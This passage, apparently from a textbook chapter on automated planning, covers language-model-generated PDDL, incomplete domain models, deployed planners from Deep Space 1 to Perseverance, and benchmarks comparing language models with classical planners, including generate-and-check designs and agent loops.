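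Finding a plan in a generated model is weak evidence that the model is right. Liu, Kong and colleagues found that their generated domains contained, on average, 97 to 99 per cent of the preconditions and effects in the originals. In one simple domain, 15 per cent of the effects were missing, yet planners solved every test problem. Some omissions make planning easier. If pouring a drink doesn't delete "glass clean", the planner never has to wash a glass. The comparison with the originals ignored any extra preconditions or effects that the language model had invented.

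Stricter tests of whether the PDDL matches the user's intention give mixed results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites results from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark that checks whether a generated problem is equivalent to the intended one. More than 96 per cent of the PDDL was syntactically correct, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the intended meaning. Newer models do much better on the narrower task of translating only goals. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood had six models translate the informal goals of video-game testers. All six were more than 92 per cent correct, and the best reached 96 per cent. Some of the remaining failures came from ambiguous wording or from things the domain couldn't express.

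A small error left after repair can make a planning model unusable, so *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) measures how many test cases a repaired domain passes as well as how closely the repairs match the correct ones. A close match isn't enough unless nearly all the tests pass. The study leaves out a domain with deliberately misleading names because language models rely on names as clues to what actions do.

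*Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a new domain usually has no correct model to compare with. Planner feedback is only a partial substitute. When Hua and colleagues' planner finds no plan, the larger language model looks for unstated facts that would make the goal reachable. It might infer that a running microwave must be closed, which is sensible, but a false fact can also make a problem solvable. Declaring the office door open, for example, would make the delivery problem solvable even though the real door is shut.

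### Planning with a model known to be incomplete

Subbarao Kambhampati has long argued that planning research should stop assuming complete models. His *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses* (2007) points out that in many applications the first bottleneck is getting any model at all, and proposes methods that need less modelling, even if they can do less. *Herding the Crowd* (2013) explains his distinction between two kinds of incomplete model. An *approximate* model lacks a few details, such as some preconditions, but can still generate plans. A *shallow* model contains too little to generate plans and is mainly useful for criticising plans that people propose.

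*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) formalizes planning with an approximate model. The engineer marks some preconditions and effects as possible and may give each a probability. Each way of including or leaving out these entries is a candidate model, so ten uncertain entries give 1,024 candidates. A plan's *robustness* is the total probability of the candidates in which it succeeds.

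Suppose a robot has to open a door, and its plan is to turn the handle and then press a button on the wall. The handle may require a badge that the robot doesn't have, and the button may or may not open the door. If each is equally likely either way, the plan fails only if the handle needs a badge and the button does nothing:

```
badge needed with probability 0.5:   1 − 0.5 × 0.5  =  0.75
badge needed with probability 0.9:   1 − 0.9 × 0.5  =  0.55
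```

Nguyen and colleagues get the same two values in a more abstract example. They assume that a failed action changes nothing, so adding a backup action can make a plan more robust. But turning the handle twice doesn't help, because if the door needs a badge, the second attempt fails too. They translate the search for a robust plan into conformant probabilistic planning, with the correct model as the hidden fact, and solve it with Probabilistic-FF. They acknowledge that the translation can scale badly.

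The qualification problem supports Kambhampati's premise, since no model of an ordinary door is complete. But his remedy, robustness, covers only the gaps that the engineer has marked, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that one of the candidate models is correct. A plan with a robustness of 1 can still fail if the door jams and nobody thought of that possibility. *Model-Lite Case-Based Planning* (2012) argues that a planner with an incomplete model needs another source of knowledge, and uses a library of plans that worked in the past.

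Language models are now another source of domain models. In *Position* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that language models help experts write the domain model, which external programs then use to check plans. This makes a first model much easier to get, but nobody has marked its gaps. The expert's work shifts from writing the model to finding its errors, and silent errors such as a missing delete effect are the hardest to find.

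Nguyen and colleagues didn't recommend incomplete models for NASA mission planning or factory floors, where they considered detailed models both necessary and feasible.

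## Planners in deployed systems, from Deep Space 1 to the Perseverance rover

Engineers can model a spacecraft far more completely than an office, because they designed every switch and valve in it and no passersby change things unexpectedly. But a spacecraft is awkward to control from Earth. Operators traditionally work out a list of commands in advance and send it with exact times. If something breaks, the spacecraft usually enters a safe state until they find a solution. In May 1999, NASA tested an alternative on the probe Deep Space 1, in which operators sent goals and onboard software worked out the commands.

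### From goals to commands

The software, named the Remote Agent, combined a planner, an executive and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, list only two goals for the experiment: spend an hour a day determining the spacecraft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner turned the first goal into a plan in several steps:

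1. Determining the orbit requires pictures of certain asteroids. The planner got a list of them from the navigation software.
2. The camera has to point at an asteroid while it takes the pictures, so the planner added a period of pointing.
3. Pointing at the asteroid requires a turn from the previous direction. The planner got the duration of the turn from the attitude-control software and added the turn.
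4. If the pictures didn't all fit into the time available, the planner dropped those with the lowest priority.

The finished plan was a set of timelines that gave each task a range of possible start and end times. The executive chose the actual times and expanded each task into commands. For "take navigation images", it commanded a series of snapshots while checking that the camera stayed on.

A plan contained 15 to 25 tasks for the executive and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, using about a quarter of a slow processor built to withstand radiation. To avoid a long pause between plans, the planner could schedule the computation of the next plan as a task in the current one. With the handwritten search rules that Jónsson and colleagues had added, one plan took 649 search steps, compared with a minimum of about 415. But the rules could exclude valid plans, so the planner was no longer guaranteed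 to find a plan whenever one existed.

Livingstone's model described each component by its possible modes, such as "on", "off" and "stuck on" for a switch. It tracked the executive's commands and predicted the sensor readings in rough terms, such as "the current is not zero". If the readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of modes that explained them. Suppose the executive turns on a switch, but its position sensor still reads "off". The sensor is probably broken if current is flowing; otherwise, the switch probably is. Livingstone then used the same model to find the least demanding repair. Most components also had an "unknown" mode, which covered failures that nobody had foreseen. This is a partial answer to the qualification problem, since a program can detect a fault without a list of every possible fault.

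When a command failed, the executive first tried Livingstone's repairs, using spare time that the planner had left in the task. If none worked, it discarded the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan based on the spacecraft's actual condition.

### The bug that 3,000 runs missed

The original schedule began with a 12-hour run of a plan made on the ground, followed by six days using the planner on board. The Deep Space 1 team later limited engine use to 12 hours and ruled out switching the camera off after each use, so the engineers compressed the six days into two. The team then lost a week to an unrelated fault on the spacecraft and skipped the 12-hour run.

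The Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. The engineers had arranged false sensor readings that made the camera's switch appear stuck. After several attempts to turn the camera off failed, the planner produced a new plan that left it on. But at about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the ion engine was still running when it should have stopped. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the first run lasted 29 hours. The plan was therefore stuck for at least the last nine hours.

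The cause was a timing error between two tasks in the executive that ran concurrently and sent each other signals. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct it:

| Step | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks for a new signal and finds none | |
| 2 | | sends a signal |
| 3 | goes to sleep until the next signal | |
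| 4 | | waits for a signal from the first task |

The signal came after the check but before the first task went to sleep, so the first task missed it. Each task then waited for the other, which is called a deadlock. The remedy is a *critical section*, which prevents any other task from running between the check and the sleep.

JPL reports that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without encountering this bug. If each run had had a one-in-1,000 chance of a deadlock, there would have been a 95 per cent chance of at least one. So either the flight was very unlucky, or the timing on the spacecraft differed from the timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues point towards the second explanation, because the order in which tasks take turns is highly sensitive to the computer and the other programs running on it.

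A *model checker* avoids this dependence on luck by examining every order in which the tasks could take turns. It searches through states much as a planner does, but looks for a faulty state instead of a goal. In 1997, before the code that failed in flight existed, Havelund and colleagues used one on another part of the executive and found five errors, one with the same pattern as the later deadlock. Writing a simplified model of the code took them about 12 person-weeks, and each check took at most 20 seconds.

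After the failure, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the source code without revealing where the error was, and the group found it over a weekend. Some members first picked out a suspicious section by reading the code, helped by their memory of the 1997 error. The model checker then confirmed that the section could deadlock, so the exercise wasn't a test of model checking alone.

The Remote Agent team soon had a correction, but the Deep Space 1 project chose to fly again without it because there was too little time to test it and the bug was unlikely to recur. The engineers designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight and ran it on 21 May. It included three more simulated faults: an electronics unit that needed a reset, a broken sensor and a stuck thruster valve. Livingstone could narrow the valve fault only to one of two valves, but switching to a different control mode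 solved the problem in either case. There was also a real fault, a lost message that left the Remote Agent with an incorrect record of the engine's state, but it turned out to be harmless.

By the end of the second run, the experiment had met all its objectives. These were demonstrations, such as replanning after a simulated failure, so they showed that the approach could work but not that it was reliable enough for routine use.

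### Testing a program that writes its own plans

Operators can inspect a fixed list of commands before they send it, but not a plan that the spacecraft has yet to compute. Bernard and colleagues report that the planner was the part of the Remote Agent that the spacecraft team felt least comfortable with. To build confidence, the engineers ran an identical planner on the ground to predict what the one on board would do.

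Even so, the first plan in flight caused some alarm, because the search took a different course from the one in the rehearsal. The engineers later discovered that the spacecraft's asteroid file differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem.

During development, the team filed 580 reports of bugs and requested changes, 233 of them for the planner. About 45 per cent of the planner reports concerned its model of the spacecraft, and less than 10 per cent concerned the general search program. Late in the project, the most serious problem was that the planner sometimes ran out of time before finding a plan. The tests had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The tests also covered every pair of parameter values, but some failures depended on three values at once, such as the engine's start-up time, the length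 of a turn and the time until the next pictures.

The spacecraft might need a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day scenario, too many for the engineers to test. They identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and tested 88 starting times at, near and between them. These tests revealed two more bugs. The engineers also found that the planner would fail for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, or roughly 14 minutes out of the two days, and prepared a procedure for that case.

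Few tests could be run on the most realistic equipment, and one test system allowed only ten in four weeks. As the flight approached, the engineers so became reluctant to change the software, even to fix known bugs. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that a review board rejected six of the last ten proposed changes. The board often chose to adjust the scenario so that a bug wouldn't matter. The ground team could also shut down the whole Remote Agent with a single command, which Nayak and colleagues consider important in persuading the project to allow the experiment.

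### A satellite, a printer and a video game

NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite used a planner for much longer, from 2004 until the mission ended in 2017. Onboard programs analysed new images for signs of events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. When they detected an eruption, they could request another picture on a later orbit. The planner, CASPER, added the request to the existing plan, looked for conflicts, such as too little storage for the image, and resolved them one at a time by moving or deleting activities.

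CASPER's model included durations and limited resources, and its goals could change at any time, so several classical assumptions didn't hold. But it planned as though the satellite's state were known and each activity had one predictable outcome. When something unexpected happened, it repaired the plan.

Xerox's research centre PARC used a planner to control experimental modular printers. One had about 170 modules, including four print engines, so a sheet of paper could take many routes through it. In work published between 2005 and 2011, Wheeler Ruml, Minh Do and colleagues described the planner, which chose a route for each sheet while earlier sheets were still moving. It searched backwards from the finished sheet with A\* and used a simple temporal network to keep two sheets from occupying the same module at once. If a module jammed, the planner found new routes for the sheets already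 in the machine.

The printer suited a planner because its sensors tracked the paper and its modules nearly always behaved as the model predicted. Many sheets moved at once and new print jobs kept arriving, so the planner could not assume that actions were instantaneous, that only one happened at a time, or that the goal was fixed. Unlike the Remote Agent's planner, this one was fast enough without handwritten search rules. However, it controlled prototypes, which provide weaker evidence than years of use in a product would.

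The 2005 video game F.E.A.R. comes closest to classical planning. Its enemy soldiers used a planner modelled on STRIPS. The developer, Jeff Orkin, gave each action a weight and used A\* to find the plan with the lowest total weight. He also replaced add and delete lists with a fixed set of variables, so that a new value overwrote the old one. Some preconditions ran ordinary program code, such as a check for whether a solder had a path to safety. If the player held a door shut, a soldier's plan to walk through it failed. The next plan might be to kick the door, and if that failed too, to jump through a window.

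Most classical assumptions held within each soldier's model. The soldier had a finite set of facts, performed one action at a time and planned as if each action would succeed. The player also changed the world, which violated the assumption that only the planner does, so the soldiers had to replan often. This was practical because the plans were short and a bad one at worst made a soldier look foolish. The developers controlled both the world and the model, so they could place doors, windows and cover where the soldiers' actions would work.

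### Scheduling a day on Mars

Operators of NASA's Perseverance rover used to send it activities with fixed times. Because activity durations and Martian temperatures are hard to predict, they allowed generous margins, and the rover sat idle whenever an activity finished early. Engineers had already seen this waste in data from the earlier rover Curiosity. JPL began developing a remedy, the Onboard Planner, in 2016 and put it into regular use on 5 October 2023 (Chien 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines 2026) says the planner is meant to reduce wasted time and energy by making scheduling decisions on the spot.

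Scientists and engineers still choose the rover's activities. The Onboard Planner decides when to do them and adds the heating, waking and sleeping that they require. Despite its name, most of its work is therefore scheduling. It computes a new schedule when:

- a new plan from Earth takes effect,
- the rover wakes up,
- an activity fails, or the rover's software blocks or aborts it,
- an activity ends earlier or later than scheduled by more than a set amount, or
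- a timer runs out, which happens about once an hour while the rover is awake.

The planner places activities in the schedule one at a time and never moves one it has already placed. Suppose the rover is free from 10:00 to 12:00 and has to take pictures for an hour, at any time, and make a one-hour drive that must start by 10:30. If the planner considers the pictures first and places them at 10:00, the drive can't start until 11:00, which is too late. A search with backtracking would move the pictures to 11:00 and fit in both. The people who prepare the plan may therefore have to pay attention to the order in which the planner considers the activities.

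In return, the computing time is predictable. Chien's team derived that it grows at most with the cube of the number of activities, so doubling the activities makes the computation at most about eight times as long. A search that tried every combination could take exponentially longer. The team also replaced the numerical calculation of heating times with a lookup table, because a lookup takes constant time and is certain to finish.

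The rover has to warm its motors and some instruments to a safe temperature before using them. This takes longer and uses more energy in the cold morning than later in the day. Two activities that need the same part of the rover to be warm can share the heating if they are scheduled close together. The energy an activity uses therefore depends on when it runs and on the activities scheduled around it, whereas a classical planning model would assign each action a fixed amount.

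The rover also has to nap during the day to save its battery, because it uses more power than it generates just by being awake. Most activities need its main computer to be on, so moving one can change when the rover has to wake up and how much energy is left for everything else.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had handled 384 plans covering 656 Martian days. It had run 10,688 scheduling cycles, and the rover had carried out 11,864 activities that people had requested, which is about 16 new schedules and 18 activities per Martian day. Chien (2026), in a later talk also titled *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives the same daily average up to December 2025, when the planner had been in use for over 700 Martian days.

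### Introducing a planner to a working rover

The planner's software connects to the rover's heating, battery estimates, communications and fault protection, so an error could threaten the whole mission. The engineers also couldn't test every schedule, since any delay or change in temperature might lead to a different one. They mainly tested individual functions, then added realistic scenarios by converting plans that Perseverance had already carried out. The rollout took more than a year:

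| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | trials on a test rover on Earth |
| February to May 2023 | weekly walkthroughs with scientists |
| May to July 2023 | three short trials of basic functions on Mars |
| August 2023 | final rehearsal on the test rover |
| 5 October 2023 | start of regular use |

More than 150 staff also completed a training course before the planner went into service. Operators could predict when each activity in a fixed schedule would happen, but with the planner they had to decide how much freedom to give the rover. For example, they can set a cutoff for an earlier activity so that it can't delay a drive past its latest safe start time.

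Chien's team left out at least one feature it had developed. While the planner computes a new schedule, the rover continues with the old one for a set period, and the new schedule can change only what comes afterwards. If this period is longer than the computation, the rover may miss a chance to start an activity sooner. The team built a model that predicted the computing time and adjusted the period to match, but decided that the benefit didn't justify the extra flight software and testing, so the planner flew with a fixed period. The rover recovers some of the lost time by starting activities earlier when the computation finishes early.

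Chien reports very few anomalies, none of which forced the operators to return to fixed schedules. They did so only for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communication. This is good evidence that the planner is dependable in its role, though Chien helped develop it and doesn't say how many smaller problems there were.

### How much did the rover gain?

The planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to a paper reported in Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system...* (2026). If spread evenly over the 656 days to September 2025, that gain would equal about 65 extra days of science.

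Chien's own figures support a gain of roughly this size, but they cover only activities that operators mark as optional, which the rover performs if it has time and energy left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, the rover completed 96 per cent of these activities, which added about 7.7 per cent to its other activities. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover ends the day with more energy in its battery, so it needs fewer days set aside for recharging and finishes long series of tasks sooner.

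The planner can also improve the rover's measurements. One of its instruments, SHERLOC, works best within a certain temperature range. When activities were scheduled at fixed times, operators started heating the instrument early to be safe, and it was often too warm by the time it took a measurement. The planner can start the heating later on a warm day, or take the measurement as soon as the instrument is ready.

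Any such estimate involves some guesswork, because the rover can't repeat the same day using the other method. The operators might also have reduced their margins over time without the planner. But the direction of the effect is plausible, since a fixed schedule can't use time that becomes free after the operators have sent it.

Scheduling is also separate from choosing a route. In December 2025, Perseverance made its first drives along routes chosen by a vision-capable AI model, as JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports.

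### Are deployed planners rare?

When Bernard and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of no operational software for autonomous agents besides the Remote Agent that included an onboard planner. Earth Observing-1 and Perseverance have since used onboard planners, but Perseverance's Onboard Planner entered regular use 24 years after the Remote Agent flew.

There are more examples of deployed planners if we include software that doesn't control a machine directly. From 2004, operators on Earth used a tool called MAPGEN to prepare daily plans for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. MAPGEN grew out of the same line of work as the Remote Agent's planner, and the operators could edit its plans before sending them. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military used a program called DART to plan the transport of people and cargo, although much of this work was scheduling. Task-hierarchy planners controlled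 enemies in Killzone 2 (2009) and the robotic animals in Horizon Zero Dawn (2017), two video games that together ran on millions of consoles.

These examples contradict the broad claim that industry doesn't use planners. A narrower claim fits them better: few autonomous machines run a general-purpose planner on a purely classical model. Of the five systems described in detail here, only F.E.A.R. comes close, and its machine is simulated. In all five, people decide much of what happens, and the engineers keep the search small:

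| System | People decide | The planner decides | What keeps the search small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | goals and safety rules | tasks, their order and time ranges | handwritten search rules |
| Earth Observing-1 | which events to look for | which pictures fit, and when | repairing an existing plan |
| Xerox printers | print jobs | each sheet's route and timing | planning one sheet at a time |
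| F.E.A.R. | goals, actions and costs | the sequence of actions | short plans |
| Perseverance | activities and their limits | timing, heating and sleep | no backtracking |

The need for speed explains some of these limits, especially for the printers, which had a fraction of a second to plan each sheet. On the spacecraft, testing was at least as important. A more powerful planner can respond to more situations, but it also gives engineers more behaviours to check. The Remote Agent team restricted the scenario, which was possible for an experiment lasting a few days. Perseverance's planner has to work for years, so its engineers restricted the algorithm instead.

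Cost is another reason many machines do without a planner. NASA spent $8 million developing the Remote Agent, and although other missions could reuse its search programs, each would need a new model and new tests. A robot that performs the same few tasks every day can often manage with a script or a behaviour tree. A planner is worth the expense when conditions vary too much for anyone to write the responses in advance, or when, as on Mars, each wasted hour is expensive.

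## Language models as planners

Much of the work in using a planner is writing its domain model. A large language model can skip this step. Given a task in English or PDDL, it writes a plan directly, even in a domain that nobody has prepared it for, but the plan is not guaranteed to work.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, then picks one and adds it to the text. Unlike a classical planner, it keeps no list of states to explore, and it can write an action whose preconditions are false. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, where they can track states, try alternatives and abandon dead ends. These steps may therefore contain a kind of search, though it can make mistakes or miss plans.

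For the three-block puzzle, where C starts on A, a language model might write a plan that begins "pick up B, stack B on C, unstack C from A." This looks plausible because B belongs on C in the goal. To check such a plan, researchers convert the text into PDDL actions and run the validator VAL. VAL would stop at the third action because B is now on top of C.

### The early failures

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) was the standard early test of planning in language models. Its main set has 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks each. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, solved 206 of them. In a separate task, it correctly predicted the state after a given sequence of actions in only 191 of 600 cases. This task requires no search, only tracking how each action changes the state, so GPT-4 had trouble with that as well as with finding plans.

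PlanBench also includes scrambled versions of its problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of actions, facts and objects. The change makes no difference to a classical planner. But Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-4 solved only 26 of the 600 problems with misleading words and 12 with random strings. They concluded that language models rely mainly on pattern matching. Training GPT-3 further on 1,000 solved blocks problems raised its score from 6 to only 122.

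Kambhampati, who co-wrote both papers, argued that planning requires knowing which actions exist and what they do, and then arranging them so that they don't interfere. Language models have broad knowledge that helps with the first part, but Valmeekam and colleagues found them very bad at the second. Many apparent successes, such as wedding plans, hardly test whether a model can arrange actions correctly, because nobody checks the plan strictly. If a user keeps pointing out errors until the plan works, the user may be doing the planning.

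In their 2024 position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues summed up this view as "LLMs can't plan, but can help planning". The 2023 experiments had already supported the claim that they can help. The planner LPG repaired faulty plans from language models in fewer search steps than it needed when starting from an empty or random plan. Sending VAL's error messages back to the language model also increased the number of correct plans.

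### The 360-problem test

The first half of that summary no longer holds for the strongest models. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight competition domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first released in November 2025 and updated in 2026. Many of the problems were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in the blocks world.

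Each language model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to do the search. VAL checked the plans. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners tested, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA (204). Two older models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, solved none and 20. The table shows the results by domain, with 45 problems in each:

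| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches and allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
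| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead depends on Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 89 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Both domains have repetitive plans, and in Spanner, heuristics that ignore deletions also lead a planner past the spanners it needs. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 problems and Gemini solved 156. Scorpion Maidu kept its lead in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. Scorpion Maidu and the other two classical planners in the study solved every Miconic problem.

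The language models still solved fewer problems when the names were scrambled, but the drop was much smaller than in 2023. Gemini solved 14 fewer and GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. In its working, Gemini often recognised a scrambled domain from its structure, for example by noticing that the actions push boxes around a grid. It did this in the blocks world, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, so its training may have helped it there. But it solved only seven fewer problems across the four domains it never recognised, so memory of familiar domains can't explain most of its success.

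The language models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. DeepSeek R1, one of the language models, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory, yet it solved only 157 problems. The comparison counted any valid plan as a success, regardless of length. Language models can't guarantee a shortest plan, so optimal planners have a clear advantage when users need that guarantee.

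### Longer plans and newer models

In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in the blocks world and all 48 in Gripper. With five minutes per problem, Fast Downward solved 13 in the blocks world and 7 in Gripper. The temporal planner OPTIC solved 22 and 31, respectively. The problems were deliberately chosen to be hard for classical planners, so the test shows that GPT-5.2 can solve such problems but is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

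Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at plan length as well. They gave Gemini 3 Pro four sets of increasingly large blocks problems, in which certain "goal blocks" had to end up in one new tower. LAMA had only 60 seconds per problem, much less than in the competitions:

| What grows | Problems | Solved by Gemini | With a shortest plan | Solved by LAMA |
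|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height and number of towers, number of goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height of towers, one goal block in total | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

In the first three sets, a simple procedure always gives a shortest plan: clear everything above the goal blocks onto the table, then build the new tower. With two goal blocks in each tower, this procedure can waste moves, and Gemini found a shortest plan much less often. This suggests that it was following a good procedure rather than comparing alternatives to find the shortest plan. Its working was about 47 tokens long per step of the plan, which fits this explanation because a broad search would normally grow much faster than the plan.

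Gemini's longest valid plan in the standard version of these tests had 1,122 steps, but on some of the largest problems it wrote only a fragment of a plan. Long plans leave little room for mistakes. If each step independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, a 1,122-step plan works only 33 per cent of the time. Corrêa and colleagues report a valid GPT-5 plan with 1,729 steps. At the same error rate, a plan of that length would work only 18 per cent of the time.

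Smaller models are weak at judging whether a fact can ever become true and which facts every plan must achieve. Classical planners get much of their guidance from estimates of this kind. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgments of whether an action is applicable and what it changes, but made little difference to the first two kinds of judgment. The study doesn't establish whether the largest models share this weakness.

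Predicate names can also still affect how well a language model plans. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the predicates in a set of blocks problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent, although the problems were otherwise unchanged. The model gave a plan for every problem, including those it got wrong.

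### Generate and check

Kambhampati's group calls its alternative to direct planning *LLM-Modulo*. In its simplest form, a language model and a validator work in a loop:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. The validator accepts the plan if it is valid.
3. Otherwise, the validator reports what went wrong, such as "step 3 fails because C is not clear", and the language model tries again.

Any plan that the loop accepts is valid in the planning model, however unreliable the language model is. But the loop may never find a plan, and repeated failure doesn't mean there isn't one. A complete classical search can prove that no plan exists, given enough time and memory.

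Even if the model gets no feedback, a validator makes repeated attempts useful because it can identify a valid plan among them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68 per cent of Corrêa and colleagues' problems in one attempt. If its failures were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed 97 per cent of the time. The real gain would be smaller, since the model would probably fail on the same large problems each time.

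A language model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain, so users don't have to query the model for each new problem. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had language models write a strategy in structured English and then turn it into Python. To test the strategy, a language model followed it on a few small problems and VAL checked the resulting plans. One strategy for delivering packages left out unloading a package from the truck before loading it onto an aircraft. VAL caught the error, and the language model added the missing step before writing any code.

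With DeepSeek-V3.2, the programs solved an average of 82 per cent of the test problems across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test problem. The researchers checked by hand that these programs also solve every other problem the domain's generator can produce. This is a much stronger result than a set of correct plans, but it depends on the domain having a strategy that needs little search.

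A language model can also write the PDDL and leave the search to a planner. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini succeeded on the Tower of Hanoi 73 per cent of the time alone and 91 per cent of the time with their PDDL-based system. As language models get better at planning directly, these designs will matter less for finding plans, but users who need a guarantee that a plan is valid will still need to have it checked.

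Many everyday tasks, however, have no model to check a plan against. A main attraction of language models is that they can plan without one, but plans made this way lack VAL's guarantee.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers used a generate-and-check design to choose routes for the Perseverance rover, a task that has no PDDL model. Operators normally mark out a drive with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. Anthropic's language model Claude chose the waypoints instead for drives of 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

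Claude planned the route on Earth, using images taken from orbit and data on the steepness of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that the engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then tested the commands on JPL's simulated copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars.

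JPL describes the route as made without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed it and made minor changes. In one narrow corridor, the rover's drivers divided the route more precisely because pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly.

The engineers therefore had Claude write the first draft of the route and its commands, but decided themselves whether it was safe to drive. The rover's existing navigation system still steered around obstacles between waypoints. The engineers estimate that Claude could halve their route-planning time. Two successful drives show that the method can work, but they are too few to measure how often it would fail without the checks.

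### Planning one action at a time

A language-model agent mixes planning with acting. The model writes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and ordinary software carries it out. The result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action. In a common version called ReAct, the model also writes brief reasoning before each action. Like PRS, such an agent can respond to what it finds, but it doesn't need people to write its procedures in advance.

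This loop drops most of the classical assumptions. The agent can start without knowing the whole state and look things up as it goes. Its actions can fail, other people can change the files it is working on, and the user can change the goal halfway through. The loop allows an agent to handle these situations but doesn't ensure that it will.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared planning in advance with planning while acting. The study described 50 tasks in English and used a hidden PDDL model to check every action. An inapplicable action ended the attempt, as though it had done irreversible damage. Agents could inspect the current state until they reached their call limit.

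The best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 16 of the 40 solvable tasks, while the same model solved 31 with its best method for planning in advance. In principle, an agent could do at least as well as a planner working in advance, because it could collect the full description in four calls, write a complete plan and then carry it out. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions, and so resembled Kinny and Georgeff's "bold" agents, which carry on without reconsidering. A second copy of the model, acting as a critic, didn't help because it had only the same history and couldn't inspect the state.

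The other ten tasks were impossible. Across all models and methods, the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, and agents usually continued until they made an invalid move. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose older models without built-in reasoning, so their figures probably understate what current agents can do. An environment that merely rejected invalid actions would also have been easier for the agents.

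Tests of newer models show related problems. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), adding irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's score from 77 to 55 per cent when it had to write a whole plan, and from 85 to 79 per cent when it chose one step at a time. Planning step by step seems to make distractions less harmful, but the agent can't check a whole plan before starting.

A language model's work can look finished and still violate hard constraints. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 as generally good at dividing up tasks and using tools, but in a calendar task the model produced files that looked valid yet scheduled people when they were unavailable. Its failures mostly involved exact requirements and workflow steps that it couldn't undo.

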